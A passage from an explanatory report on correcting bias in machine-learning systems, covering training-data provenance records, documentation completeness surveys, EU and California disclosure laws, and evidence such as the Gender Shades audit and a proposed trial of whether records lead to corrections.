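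That explanation is plausible, but successive models differ in many ways besides their bias training, and none of these studies compared the same model with and without that training. Karvonen and Marks ruled out one alternative. They suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the preference for Black and female candidates, but the preference remained about the same size when they removed those phrases.

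Experiments on a single model are better evidence that corrections can overshoot. Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B to prefer anti-stereotyped sentences using direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. The stereotype score kept falling as training continued, and would drop below 50% unless someone stopped the training at the right moment. With ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, it was hard to bring the score down to 50%.

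Reversing a bias doesn't cancel the earlier one, because it harms different people. A man rejected by a model because of his name gains nothing from an older model's preference for men, and Title VII's wording protects him too. Developers should therefore track the direction of each gap as well as its size, and include some test cases that the correction shouldn't change. They should also measure a model's gaps before trying to correct them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in five newer models, and correcting such a model could create the disparity the correction was meant to prevent.

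### Matching the correction to the cause

| Cause | Corrections that address it | Corrections that may only hide it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Relabel and retrain; drop unreliable raters | Reweighting, penalties, separate thresholds | Who rated whom, with what instructions; independent evidence of performance |
| Badly chosen target | Predict a different outcome | Separate thresholds, more data | Why the developer chose the target; other outcomes for the same people |
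| Too few examples of a group | Collect more examples | Separate thresholds | How the data were collected; counts by group; what cleaning removed |
| Inputs that reveal little about a group | Collect better inputs; human review | More examples of the same kind, penalties | Meaning and source of each input; errors by group |
| Proxies that let a model learn biased labels | Relabel; drop or replace the proxy | Hiding names alone | Origin of each input; how well the inputs predict group membership |
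| Stereotypes from pretraining | Fine-tuning, model editing, removing group directions | Instructions | Text sources and filters; saved copies of the model from each stage |
| Skewed fine-tuning or preference data | Replace the data and fine-tune again; unlearn it if retraining costs too much | Instructions | Which person or model wrote or ranked each reply; which examples each training run used |
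| Reaction to names or other group signals | Hide the signals; remove group directions | Instructions | The exact prompt and model version; results of matched tests |
| Recruiters' overrides | New review rules; second readers who don't see names | Any change to the model | Each score, override, reviewer and reason |
| Overcorrection | Weaken or withdraw the earlier correction | A further correction in the opposite direction | What each correction changed, and the gaps before and after it |

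## What provenance records contain and how complete they are

If managers underrated some of group B's workers, the screening company can discard the most biased ratings only if someone recorded which manager gave each one. Many provenance records don't include this detail. A datasheet describes a whole dataset. A lineage graph shows which datasets developers built from which others. A processing log lists the steps that turned raw data into training data, and a tag gives the history of a single example.

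| Record | A question about bias it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How many people in the data belong to group B? | Did some managers rate group B more harshly than others did? |
| Lineage graph | Do two datasets share a source that auditors have found to be skewed? | How much of that source survives in each dataset? |
| Processing log | Did a cleaning step remove more people from group B? | Are the remaining ratings correct? |
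| Tag on each example | Which ratings came from manager 7? | Was manager 7 unfair? |

A datasheet mostly contains totals and descriptions, and its makers could add the three numbers of the Data Bias Profile. But an entry such as "managers rated 28% of group B suitable" would be the same whether all 20 managers were slightly harsh or three were very harsh.

A lineage graph is useful when a company builds on other people's data. Suppose the company fine-tunes an open language model on two public collections of requests and replies. If the graph shows that both contain replies from the same old chatbot, the company knows the chatbot's preferences may count twice. But the graph wouldn't show whether somebody later rewrote most of those replies.

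Suppose the company starts with records of 1,100 past workers from group A and 650 from group B. An analyst deletes everyone with less than six months of ratings, which removes 100 people (9%) from group A and 150 (23%) from group B. A processing log entry reading "removed 250 of 1,750 rows" would not show this difference. The analyst has to record the counts by group, or keep the deleted rows so that an auditor can count them later.

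Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, list what a provenance log should contain: who collected the data and when, the criteria for including or excluding examples, each cleaning step with its date and the person responsible, and who labelled the data and when. They note that popular tracking tools such as MLflow can store versions of datasets and models but aren't built to record cleaning steps. Their own log follows a web standard whose three basic elements are an entity (such as a dataset), an activity (such as deleting rows) and an agent (the person or program responsible). As a test, they used the log of a simple regression model to repeat its training in Excel and got the same formula. This shows that a log can be complete enough to rebuild a very simple model, but the rebuilt model would have the same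 bias as the original.

### The fields that matter for the screening model

If a few managers gave most of the 60 wrong ratings to people in group B who had studied abroad, the company can replace those managers' ratings. If the errors are spread evenly over all 20 managers, the auditor should check the rating instructions, which may have told managers to disregard foreign qualifications. Replacing a few managers' ratings would not fix that, because the others followed the same instructions. Vonderhaar and colleagues' list includes the labeller and the date but not the instructions, so a company that followed it exactly could miss this cause.

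Dates help test the explanation. If the company changed the form in 2023, the auditor can compare ratings from before and after the change and may find that only the older ones need replacing.

The record must also connect the data to a particular model version. Group B's 140 successes from 500 applications could combine a selection rate of 20% (50 of 250) under version 3 with one of 36% (90 of 250) under version 4. In that case, the company may already have fixed most of the problem. An auditor who didn't know which ratings each version was trained on might spend weeks examining the wrong ones.

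With all of this in a tag, one rating might read "manager 7, form 2, 14 March 2024, used in versions 3 and 4".

### Why a source or licence reveals little

Many records contain only a web address and a licence. The address shows where somebody got the data but not what they kept. Two teams could download the same CVs from the same website, and one of them could delete every CV with a career break. Their records would list the same address and licence, but their datasets would have different shares of women.

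A licence sets out what users may do with the data, which is not directly related to how the data describes people. It can even mislead users about those permissions. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of 3,916 public text, speech and video datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data. Only 21% of the text, measured by volume, carried a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% of the text came at least partly from sources with such a restriction.

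Combining thousands of source records makes them more informative. The same audit found that organisations in North America and Europe created the datasets containing 93% of the text, while those in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the text, speech or video. The imbalance between countries had not improved significantly since 2013. These findings are evidence of whose data developers rely on, but they don't measure how any model treats people from those regions.

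The audit also found that the most common source recorded for machine-written datasets, at 15%, was "ChatGPT, version unspecified". Different OpenAI models have favoured different groups in hiring tests, so an auditor who knew only that "ChatGPT" wrote a dataset couldn't predict even the direction of a possible skew.

### How complete the records are

Early surveys found that most public datasets had almost no documentation. In July 2022, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, hosted 6,758 datasets. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 1,925 of them had a dataset card, the site's version of a datasheet, that wasn't blank. In a random sample of 321 of these cards, 41% covered the licence, 18% the source of the data and 12% the people who labelled it. If the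 sample was typical, about 3% of the datasets on the site had a card with information about the labellers.

Popular datasets had similar gaps. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked 100 of the most used datasets on four websites. They read only the page from which users download the data, so they may have missed details in research papers. 95% of the pages described previous uses of the data and 79% gave the terms of use. Only 39% described how the makers had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and 19% gave the dates of collection. None explained how the makers managed older versions.

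The fields a website provides make a large difference to what people record. Hugging Face's dataset cards have a tag for information about the people who cleaned or labelled the data, and 44% of the datasets there included some. None of the datasets on the other three sites did. Adding a field to a form is therefore an easy way to get more of this information, although people may fill it in badly.

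Even when records exist, they can be hard to use together. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or similar data and examined the documents for nine voice datasets. The documents described speakers so differently that developers could not readily compare them, which made it harder to reduce bias. One interviewee needed to know the speakers' gender to balance the training data and test the system, but sometimes couldn't find it even after searching the dataset itself.

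The newest large survey, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), covers models instead of datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman selected 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and used a program to turn each model's page into an AI bill of materials, a standard machine-readable list of a model's components, sources and licences. Basic fields such as the model's name were always present, but on average only 19.5% of the model card section was complete. About 73% of the models had a licence and 39% named any dataset.

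Counting filled fields can overstate how complete a record is. Nearly every bill of materials had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions, about one in 460, contained more than placeholder text. However, the program may have missed information that appears only in a linked paper, so the true figures for some fields could be somewhat higher.

According to *AdaQE-CG* (2026), documentation tends to be better for popular models and datasets, and worse for datasets labelled by crowds of online workers. The correlation between crowd labelling and complete documentation was −0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1. An auditor would particularly want to know who labelled these datasets and what instructions the labellers had.

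People are also choosing less transparent models than they used to. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face. Models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. (This matches the 39% in Erfan and colleagues' survey only by coincidence, since one figure counts downloads and the other counts models.)

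The largest developers reveal little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies were least open. The fall exaggerates how much practice changed, because the researchers had changed many of the items and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Still, six companies that appeared in both editions all lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Some of the new items, such as the instructions companies give to people who write training data, are close to what a bias auditor needs.

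### Rebuilding lineage afterwards

When developers haven't recorded where a dataset came from, others can try to work it out from published documents. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system of AI agents that does this for fine-tuning data. The system confirms that a dataset exists on Hugging Face, checks when it appeared, and collects its page and any linked papers, blog posts and code. Several agents then read these documents and list the datasets its makers used, leaving out those mentioned only as a comparison or a test. Each entry includes the type of use, a confidence level and the supporting passage. Another agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to official ones and discards claims without evidence. Human experts review low-confidence entries.

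The system repeats the process for every source it finds. Starting from 70 prominent datasets, it built a graph of 411 datasets and 941 links. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, started from 83 datasets and reached 430, with 971 links.

Some errors come from the agents, which can invent a source or confuse two datasets with similar names. The follow-up removes some of these errors by dropping any link whose supposed source is newer than the dataset built from it. Small error rates can add up over a long chain. The longest chain in the 2025 graph, for a mathematics dataset, had 11 links. If each link had a 95% chance of being right, a chain of five links would be completely right 77% of the time, and a chain of 11 links 57%.

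Missing links are harder to deal with than doubtful ones, because an expert can check a doubtful link against the passage that supports it but has nothing to check when the dataset's makers never reported a source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't recover sources that makers omitted or deliberately hid. A rebuilt graph is therefore better evidence that a dataset contains a particular source than that it doesn't.

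The graph can reveal problems that no single datasheet would. Li and colleagues found that a dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The questions had not been added directly but came from two older datasets that included the benchmark. In another collection, 46% of the examples were redundant because it included both a source and a larger dataset that already contained that source. Stereotyped replies could spread and multiply in the same way. However, neither project looked for group disparities, and copied test questions are much easier to recognise than an inherited preference.

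### Legal duties to keep or publish records

| Law | Systems covered | Who can see the record | What it asks for that helps against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, data governance and technical documentation | High-risk systems, including hiring tools | Regulators | Origin of the data, labelling and cleaning, checks for bias |
| EU AI Act, training-content summary | General-purpose models | Anyone | Main types of source, including users' data and machine-written data |
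| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI | Anyone | Sources, types of label, cleaning and its purpose, dates |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to what an auditor needs. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. It also covers where the data came from and how developers labelled and cleaned it. Article 11 and Annex IV require developers to describe these steps in technical documentation, which the Act calls "datasheets". A regulator could learn from this documentation that the screening company used managers' ratings and removed workers with short records from the data. The Act doesn't explicitly require developers to record who gave each rating, so the documentation could meet the legal requirements without letting anyone remove one manager's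 influence. Rejected applicants have no general right to read it.

The Act requires the training-content summary, by contrast, mainly so that people can enforce their rights, such as copyright and data protection, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The official template is six pages long and covers public and private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data. Its section on processing is about limits on text and data mining and the removal of illegal content. A developer could complete that section without explaining how filters affected different groups or how labellers made their choices.

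Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries up to 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office was not due to start enforcing it until August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data behind their generative AI systems, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. It wouldn't apply to the screening company if its model only produces scores. Companies it does cover may be able to comply with a short, general answer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reviews the first disclosures and judges them too vague to help anyone change how companies train their models. Google, for instance, published one brief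 statement for all its generative AI services, from Search and YouTube to Gemini, so an auditor can't tell from it which data went into which model.

### The case against fuller records

Provenance is much easier to record when the data is created than afterwards. Noting the manager, the form and the date takes seconds when a manager submits a rating, but finding them years later may be impossible. For their 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues traced datasets by hand through chains of websites, code and papers, and they describe the work as onerous. Storage is a smaller problem, since 200-byte tags on a billion documents would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. For language models, the hardest part is finding out who wrote a web page, which the developer usually can't do. Full tags are therefore more realistic for fine-tuning and preference data, which developers commission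 or write themselves, than for pretraining text.

Detailed records can also threaten privacy. If manager 7 rated only one person from group B in March 2024, colleagues could identify that person from the tag without seeing a name. Replacing managers' names with codes partly protects the managers but not this worker. The company could publish totals and let only the auditor see the tags, though outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's account.

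Group membership is the most sensitive field, but without it nobody can tell whether a cleaning step removed 9% of one group and 23% of another. The EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be good enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A developer who wants to repeat the audit later should save the counts for each group at every step before deleting the individual entries.

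Companies also object that their data is a trade secret, and rivals could learn from a detailed list of sources or from well-designed labelling instructions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines what vendors told public bodies considering their AI products, and rates the answers on training data from 1 to 3. A vendor of software that detects objects in city streets got a 1 for replying that its staff had curated "proprietary training datasets" by proprietary methods that exceeded industry standards. A vendor of a writing assistant got a 3 for explaining that it trained on a random sample of texts from its free accounts, after removing personal details. Even that answer leaves out who uses the free accounts, and paying users may write differently.

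The need for secrecy is a better reason not to publish a record than not to keep one. A vendor can show its labelling instructions to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, much as companies show their accounts to financial auditors. Some companies can also publish far more than others do. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index and disclosed six items that no other company did. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand such information before they buy, so a company whose customers never ask for it may see less reason to do the same.

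Employers also have a legal reason to avoid detailed records. If the screening company's files show that it instructed managers on its form to disregard foreign qualifications, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use them as evidence. The same files would help the company find and correct the fault before anyone sued, but a cautious legal department might prefer not to create them.

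## Whether provenance records lead to corrections

Suppose the screening company overrules its lawyers and records which manager gave each rating, when, and under what instructions. Its model will still pass only 28% of group B until somebody reads the record, uses it to find the wrong ratings, and changes the model. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and they know more about whether people read records than about whether reading them leads to corrections.

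### Whether readers notice

The most direct test of whether provenance records help people notice problems is an experiment with 23 machine learning engineers, reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Boyd gave each engineer 171 face photographs and a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops for a model that would detect faces on its security cameras and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. She had picked the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed White people. She also gave 11 randomly chosen engineers a datasheet, which acknowledged that the photographs came from a website with mostly White and male users. The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they planned what to do. Boyd then interviewed them, and asked directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

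Ten of the 11 engineers who had the datasheet read at least part of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue while they worked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would give the group that had it a lead this large about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first issue. The other three were looking at the photographs or the shops' request.

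Many of the issues engineers raised, such as privacy, consent and the consequences of a false accusation, had nothing to do with group disparities. In Boyd's breakdown by issue, five engineers with a datasheet and four without mentioned biased training data before the interview, so the datasheet made almost no difference to whether they noticed bias itself. These counts may be slightly off, because the breakdown adds up to 17 people who mentioned it at any point, while Boyd's text gives 15. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when the engineers may have needed less reminding than usual about race and policing.

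One engineer without a datasheet brought up bias in face recognition almost at once, then looked through the photographs and judged them "almost uniformly distributed". A line of percentages in a datasheet would have corrected that impression. But asking people a question might get them to think about harm nearly as well as giving them a document, since 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one issue by the end of the interview.

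They disagreed about what to do about it. Many wanted to change the mix of faces, but some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. One suggested matching the population of criminals, which could have built the effects of biased policing into the data. The methods they proposed ranged from collecting more photographs to generating artificial faces. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, but one of them decided against it because facial features differ too.

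The four engineers who considered looking for a different dataset all had the datasheet. Boyd suggests that details about the data's origin may have given them the confidence to reject it. This is the best sign in the study that a record can change people's plans as well as their awareness. But nobody trained a model, so the experiment can't show whether any of the proposals would have reduced errors for women or dark-skinned people.

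### What makers write down

Boyd filled in the datasheet herself and made sure it mentioned the skew. Ordinarily the dataset's creators would have to do this. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people at one large technology company to answer the 51 standard datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. They interviewed each person before and after.

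Several of the questions are meant to reveal possible harms, but the participants did not make that connection until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. When the form asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, five people answered with some version of "no". Others listed only restrictions from policies or regulations. One objected to speculating about the effects on people and wanted to list approved uses instead. Many gave one-line answers and skipped the follow-up questions. One participant explained that nobody rewarded them for filling out paperwork.

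If the screening company's staff filled in a datasheet this way, they might write that the labels came from managers' ratings and that the personnel department had approved their use. Both statements would be true, but a reader would learn nothing from them about the 60 good workers with bad ratings.

Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They sent all the questions at once in a 15-page Word document, although Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions to each setting. Some participants said the exercise made them think harder about their data, so clearer examples of harm might have produced better answers. Participants also wanted software to fill in as much as possible, which would save time and keep the counts up to date but remove the reflection that datasheets are meant to prompt.

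One of the teams had built a model using data of undocumented origin, and a member called the data "useless" for that reason. The team then began recording provenance in a text file next to the code. Heger and colleagues do not connect the episode with bias, but it shows that practitioners will change their habits after a missing record causes them problems.

### From an author's name to a forget set

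Once somebody suspects a source, they need to find everything that came from it. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a program that does this for authors who want their work removed from training data. The user first registers each author's name and email address, then each source file with its authors, licence and year. Whenever the developer's software writes a training record, OriginBlame calculates a hash, a code that is in practice unique to that exact text, and stores it with a link to the source file.

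The developer later splits the text into tokens and packs them into one long sequence, which normally discards the authors' names. OriginBlame therefore records how many tokens each document produced. If the first three documents produced 500, 300 and 200 tokens, the third occupies positions 801 to 1,000.

When an author asks to withdraw, the user marks that author's entry as revoked. The program follows the links from the author to the source files, and from those files to the training records or token positions, which make up the forget set. The developer can delete those records and retrain, or pass the forget set to an unlearning method. The screening company could likewise register its managers as authors and get a list of every rating from manager 7.

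The program only passes on information recorded at the source, so it can't work out who wrote an unlabelled text. Developers also can't easily add it to a dataset they have already built. Editing a record changes its hash, which breaks the link. To test a repair step, Xue rewrote 10% of the lines in a dataset, deleted 5% and added 5% new ones. The program recovered 96% to 98% of the links by looking first for exact matches and then for lines with similar meanings.

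Xue's main dataset was 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia by 482,543 contributors. At that size, finding one contributor's records took 80 milliseconds. To measure the value of deleting precisely, Xue compared deleting one contributor's records with deleting everything in a set of 10,000 records.

| Contributor | Records traced to the contributor | How many times too much the developer would delete by discarding all 10,000 |
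|---|---|---|
| InternetArchiveBot | 7,953 | 1.3 |
| Walter Grassroot | 1,712 | 5.8 |
| KLBot2 | 499 | 20 |
| HuangQQ | 99 | 101 |

The figures of 101 times and 1.3 times belong to different contributors, and both measure the loss from discarding the whole dataset, although the paper's abstract presents them as a fall from one to the other. The comparison also overstates the program's advantage, because each record came from a single page, so a plain list of the pages each person had edited would have identified the same records. The advantage over file-level records was clearer in a test on the source code of the Linux operating system. Among 1,000 files, deleting every file Linus Torvalds had worked on would have removed nine times as many lines as necessary, though in a test with about 44,000 files the figure was 1.3.

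Other people had also edited all the pages that produced the records traced to these four contributors, so removing those records would also remove other people's work. An auditor looking for bias would face a similar problem if a tag named everyone who had handled a rating. The tag would list the person who corrected a spelling mistake in a worker's file alongside the manager who called the worker unsuitable.

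Xue then tested whether a precise forget set makes unlearning work better. Xue fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on questions and answers generated from 10,000 of the Wikipedia pages. For each of three contributors, Xue had the model unlearn either the records traced to that person or a random set of the same size. With one unlearning method, the traced sets did less harm to the rest of the model's knowledge. Perplexity on the text the model should have kept (lower means better prediction) rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 with traced sets, and to about 7.5 with random sets.

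However, the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the withdrawn answers from partial prompts, compared with 76% before unlearning. A second method caused little forgetting of any kind. Xue ran each test only once and suggests that Wikipedia is an unusually hard case because many contributors repeat the same facts. The screening company could avoid the problem by retraining its much smaller model from scratch.

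### Whether removing the source helps

A complete forget set may still be the wrong thing to remove. Suppose three of the company's 20 managers gave 75 of group B's 500 ratings, called all 75 workers unsuitable, and were wrong about 45 of them. Other managers made the remaining 15 mistakes. If the company deletes the three managers' ratings, the only good workers who studied abroad left in the data are those 15, all with the wrong label. A retrained model would probably still reject applicants who studied abroad. If new raters reassess the 75 workers instead, 45 of the 60 mistakes disappear, and the model can learn that people who studied abroad often do well. The company needs the same tags for either correction, but the tags don't show which one will work.

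Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, studied the related problem of choosing which model-written texts to use for retraining. Repeated training on such text can make a model worse, so developers might use information about a text's source to decide what to keep. In the experiment, a small model wrote 160 short texts on financial risk, Armstrong kept 80 for retraining, and the retrained model wrote the next 160. One selection rule kept the texts with the least certain source detector results. Another kept the texts that were most predictable to a separate model.

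The two main rules agreed on fewer than half of the texts they kept, yet the resulting models got worse at almost the same rate. Their perplexity on human-written text rose by 7.4 points per round under the source rule, by 7.5 under the other rule, and by 7.4 when Armstrong chose texts at random. The experiment doesn't show that the two rules are equally good, because with only five runs for each, a true difference of about one point per round in either direction remains possible.

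The experiment is also weak evidence about real provenance records. The same model wrote all 160 texts in each round, so an accurate record would have listed one source for all of them. The source rule relied instead on a detector's uncertainty. Armstrong also measured general quality, not how the models treated different groups. The experiment does support the narrower point that a detector can identify sources very well even when its scores don't help in choosing training data.

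Another part of the study gives developers a reason to record sources at the time. A detector correctly identified which of seven models wrote a passage 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages and to 29.0% after a rewrite in a different style. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. A developer who recorded only "ChatGPT, version unspecified" may therefore be unable to determine the version from the text later.

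### Retracted datasets that stayed in use

A public dataset is harder to withdraw than a company's own ratings because its makers can't delete other people's copies. In April 2019, the makers of two image datasets took them offline after an investigation criticised how they had collected the pictures and how others were using them. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained pictures of celebrities' faces, and Duke University's DukeMTMC contained video of people walking on its campus. The criticism was mainly about privacy and consent, but withdrawing a dataset because of bias would present the same problem.

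Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, read nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or versions of them. For the first two datasets, which had been retracted, they sampled about a fifth of the papers. Among the sampled papers published in 2020, after the retractions, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample was typical, the total for that year was more than 600.

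This was possible because copies remained available. Two file-sharing and archive sites still offered MS-Celeb-1M, five derived datasets contained its pictures, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models already trained on it. Someone who downloaded one of these models could inherit a skew from photographs they had never seen. The original DukeMTMC seemed to have disappeared, but two derived datasets still contained its images.

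Some of the records disappeared when the original datasets were taken down. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Microsoft had published the licence on the dataset's website, which it later removed. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub collections with models trained on the data, and only three carried the same restriction. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC also did not clearly tell users to stop using the data. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but the explanation did not appear in the dataset's official channels.

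A lineage graph could help here by showing a dataset's makers which derivatives to warn people about. Peng and colleagues knew of no systematic way to find every derivative, so their counts are minimums. They also found that five derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M were "cleaned" versions with many of the images removed. A list of parent datasets would not show whether the cleaning removed more people from some groups than from others, a possibility they raise.

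Users can also ignore a warning that reaches them. In 2019 the makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild added a disclaimer against treating results on the dataset as proof that a product is fit for commercial use. Peng and colleagues identified four commercial systems that were advertised with their results on the dataset. The disclaimer has no legal force, and a good score on a famous test helps sell a product.

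### The Gender Shades audit

Companies have corrected measured disparities, though, and in the best-documented case they did so under pressure from test results. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Joy Buolamwini first noticed the disparity while building an art installation that used commercial face-analysis software to track people's heads. The software was so unreliable for darker-skinned users that her team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it in public.

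In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) then tested how accurately three commercial products classified faces as male or female. The standard test collections contained so few darker-skinned women that they assembled a new one from more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliament. Women made up 44.6% of the new collection and darker-skinned people 46.4%. A dermatologic surgeon helped classify each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into the three lightest types and the three darkest.

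In May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. None of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates from lowest to highest were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. Among women with the darkest skin type, two of the products were wrong about 47% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

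The researchers sent the results to the three companies on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. People who find security flaws in software often follow a similar procedure, warning the maker privately and publishing after a set time. Naming several competitors at once gave each a commercial reason not to respond last. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

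In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
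| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three companies narrowed the gaps by making fewer errors on darker-skinned women rather than more on lighter-skinned men. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall rate by 5.7 to 8.3. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every product.

The audit probably contributed to this. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the two companies outside the audit, Amazon and Kairos, had gaps in 2018 similar to those the three audited companies had in 2017. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was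 not specifically a response to the paper. The audit may have sped up work IBM had already begun.

The follow-up also shows why someone outside the company should measure a correction. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own reconstruction of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with more than 99% confidence. The original audit had counted every answer for which the product found a face, so IBM's figure isn't comparable to the earlier 34.7%.

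Even the independent figures apply to one task and one set of photographs. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but their paper described the collection well enough for others to rebuild it, so a developer could have tuned a product to it. Success at classifying gender also doesn't carry over to other uses of face recognition. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, depending on the algorithm.

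### What information the corrections used

The audit showed the companies which people their products failed on. To decide what to change, they also needed to know something about their training data, which they could inspect without a public record. Microsoft says it revised and expanded its training and test data, began collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Puri said IBM's new model used half a million images with a balanced mix of types and a different neural network. Since both companies changed the data and the model together, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Neither company said whether its staff had consulted provenance records.

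The face-analysis companies may have needed only a count of faces by gender and skin type to make their corrections. If a company finds that it has too few darker-skinned women, it can collect more photographs of them without knowing who took the old ones or how they reached the dataset. But more data would not correct biased labels, so we can infer little from these companies' success about how the screening company would manage without a record of its raters.

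Other cases needed different information, such as the target of the health score or the search logs that Barcelona's employment agency had not kept. In each of these cases, separate results for each group exposed the disparity, and knowledge of how people had built or used the system mattered afterward.

Provenance also affects whether a correction causes new harm. In response to the audit, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had released the pictures under permissive licences, but they had not uploaded them for face recognition and so could not have consented to that use. A provenance record giving only the website and the licence would have looked satisfactory, but properly answering a datasheet's questions about whether people knew of the collection and agreed to it would have exposed the problem.

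The companies eventually also changed how customers could use the technology. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law governing it. They could take these steps without knowing anything about their training data.

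### A trial of records

None of these studies traces a bias from a provenance record to a correction in a system in use. The engineers in Boyd's study read a record but did not fix anything. Xue's program located records for withdrawal requests, not to correct bias. The face-analysis companies fixed their products, but nobody compared them with companies that had better or worse records. A trial could test whether records lead to corrections by giving them to only some teams, then measuring the disparity that remains.

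In the first stage, the researchers could plant a different fault in each of three copies of the screening company's data. In one copy, three managers have underrated workers from group B. In another, a cleaning step has removed many of group B's good workers. In the third, the model predicts who stays for two years instead of who does the job well. A fourth copy has no fault, but the groups' selection rates still differ, so that the researchers can count unnecessary corrections.

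Each team would get a faulty or sound copy at random, along with the model and the results of an outcome audit. A third of the teams would get nothing else. Another third would also be asked directly how the model might treat groups unfairly, since Boyd's interviews suggest that asking may be enough to make people notice. The last third would get the question and a full provenance record. Each team would write down its diagnosis before changing anything, so the researchers could tell a correct diagnosis from a lucky fix.

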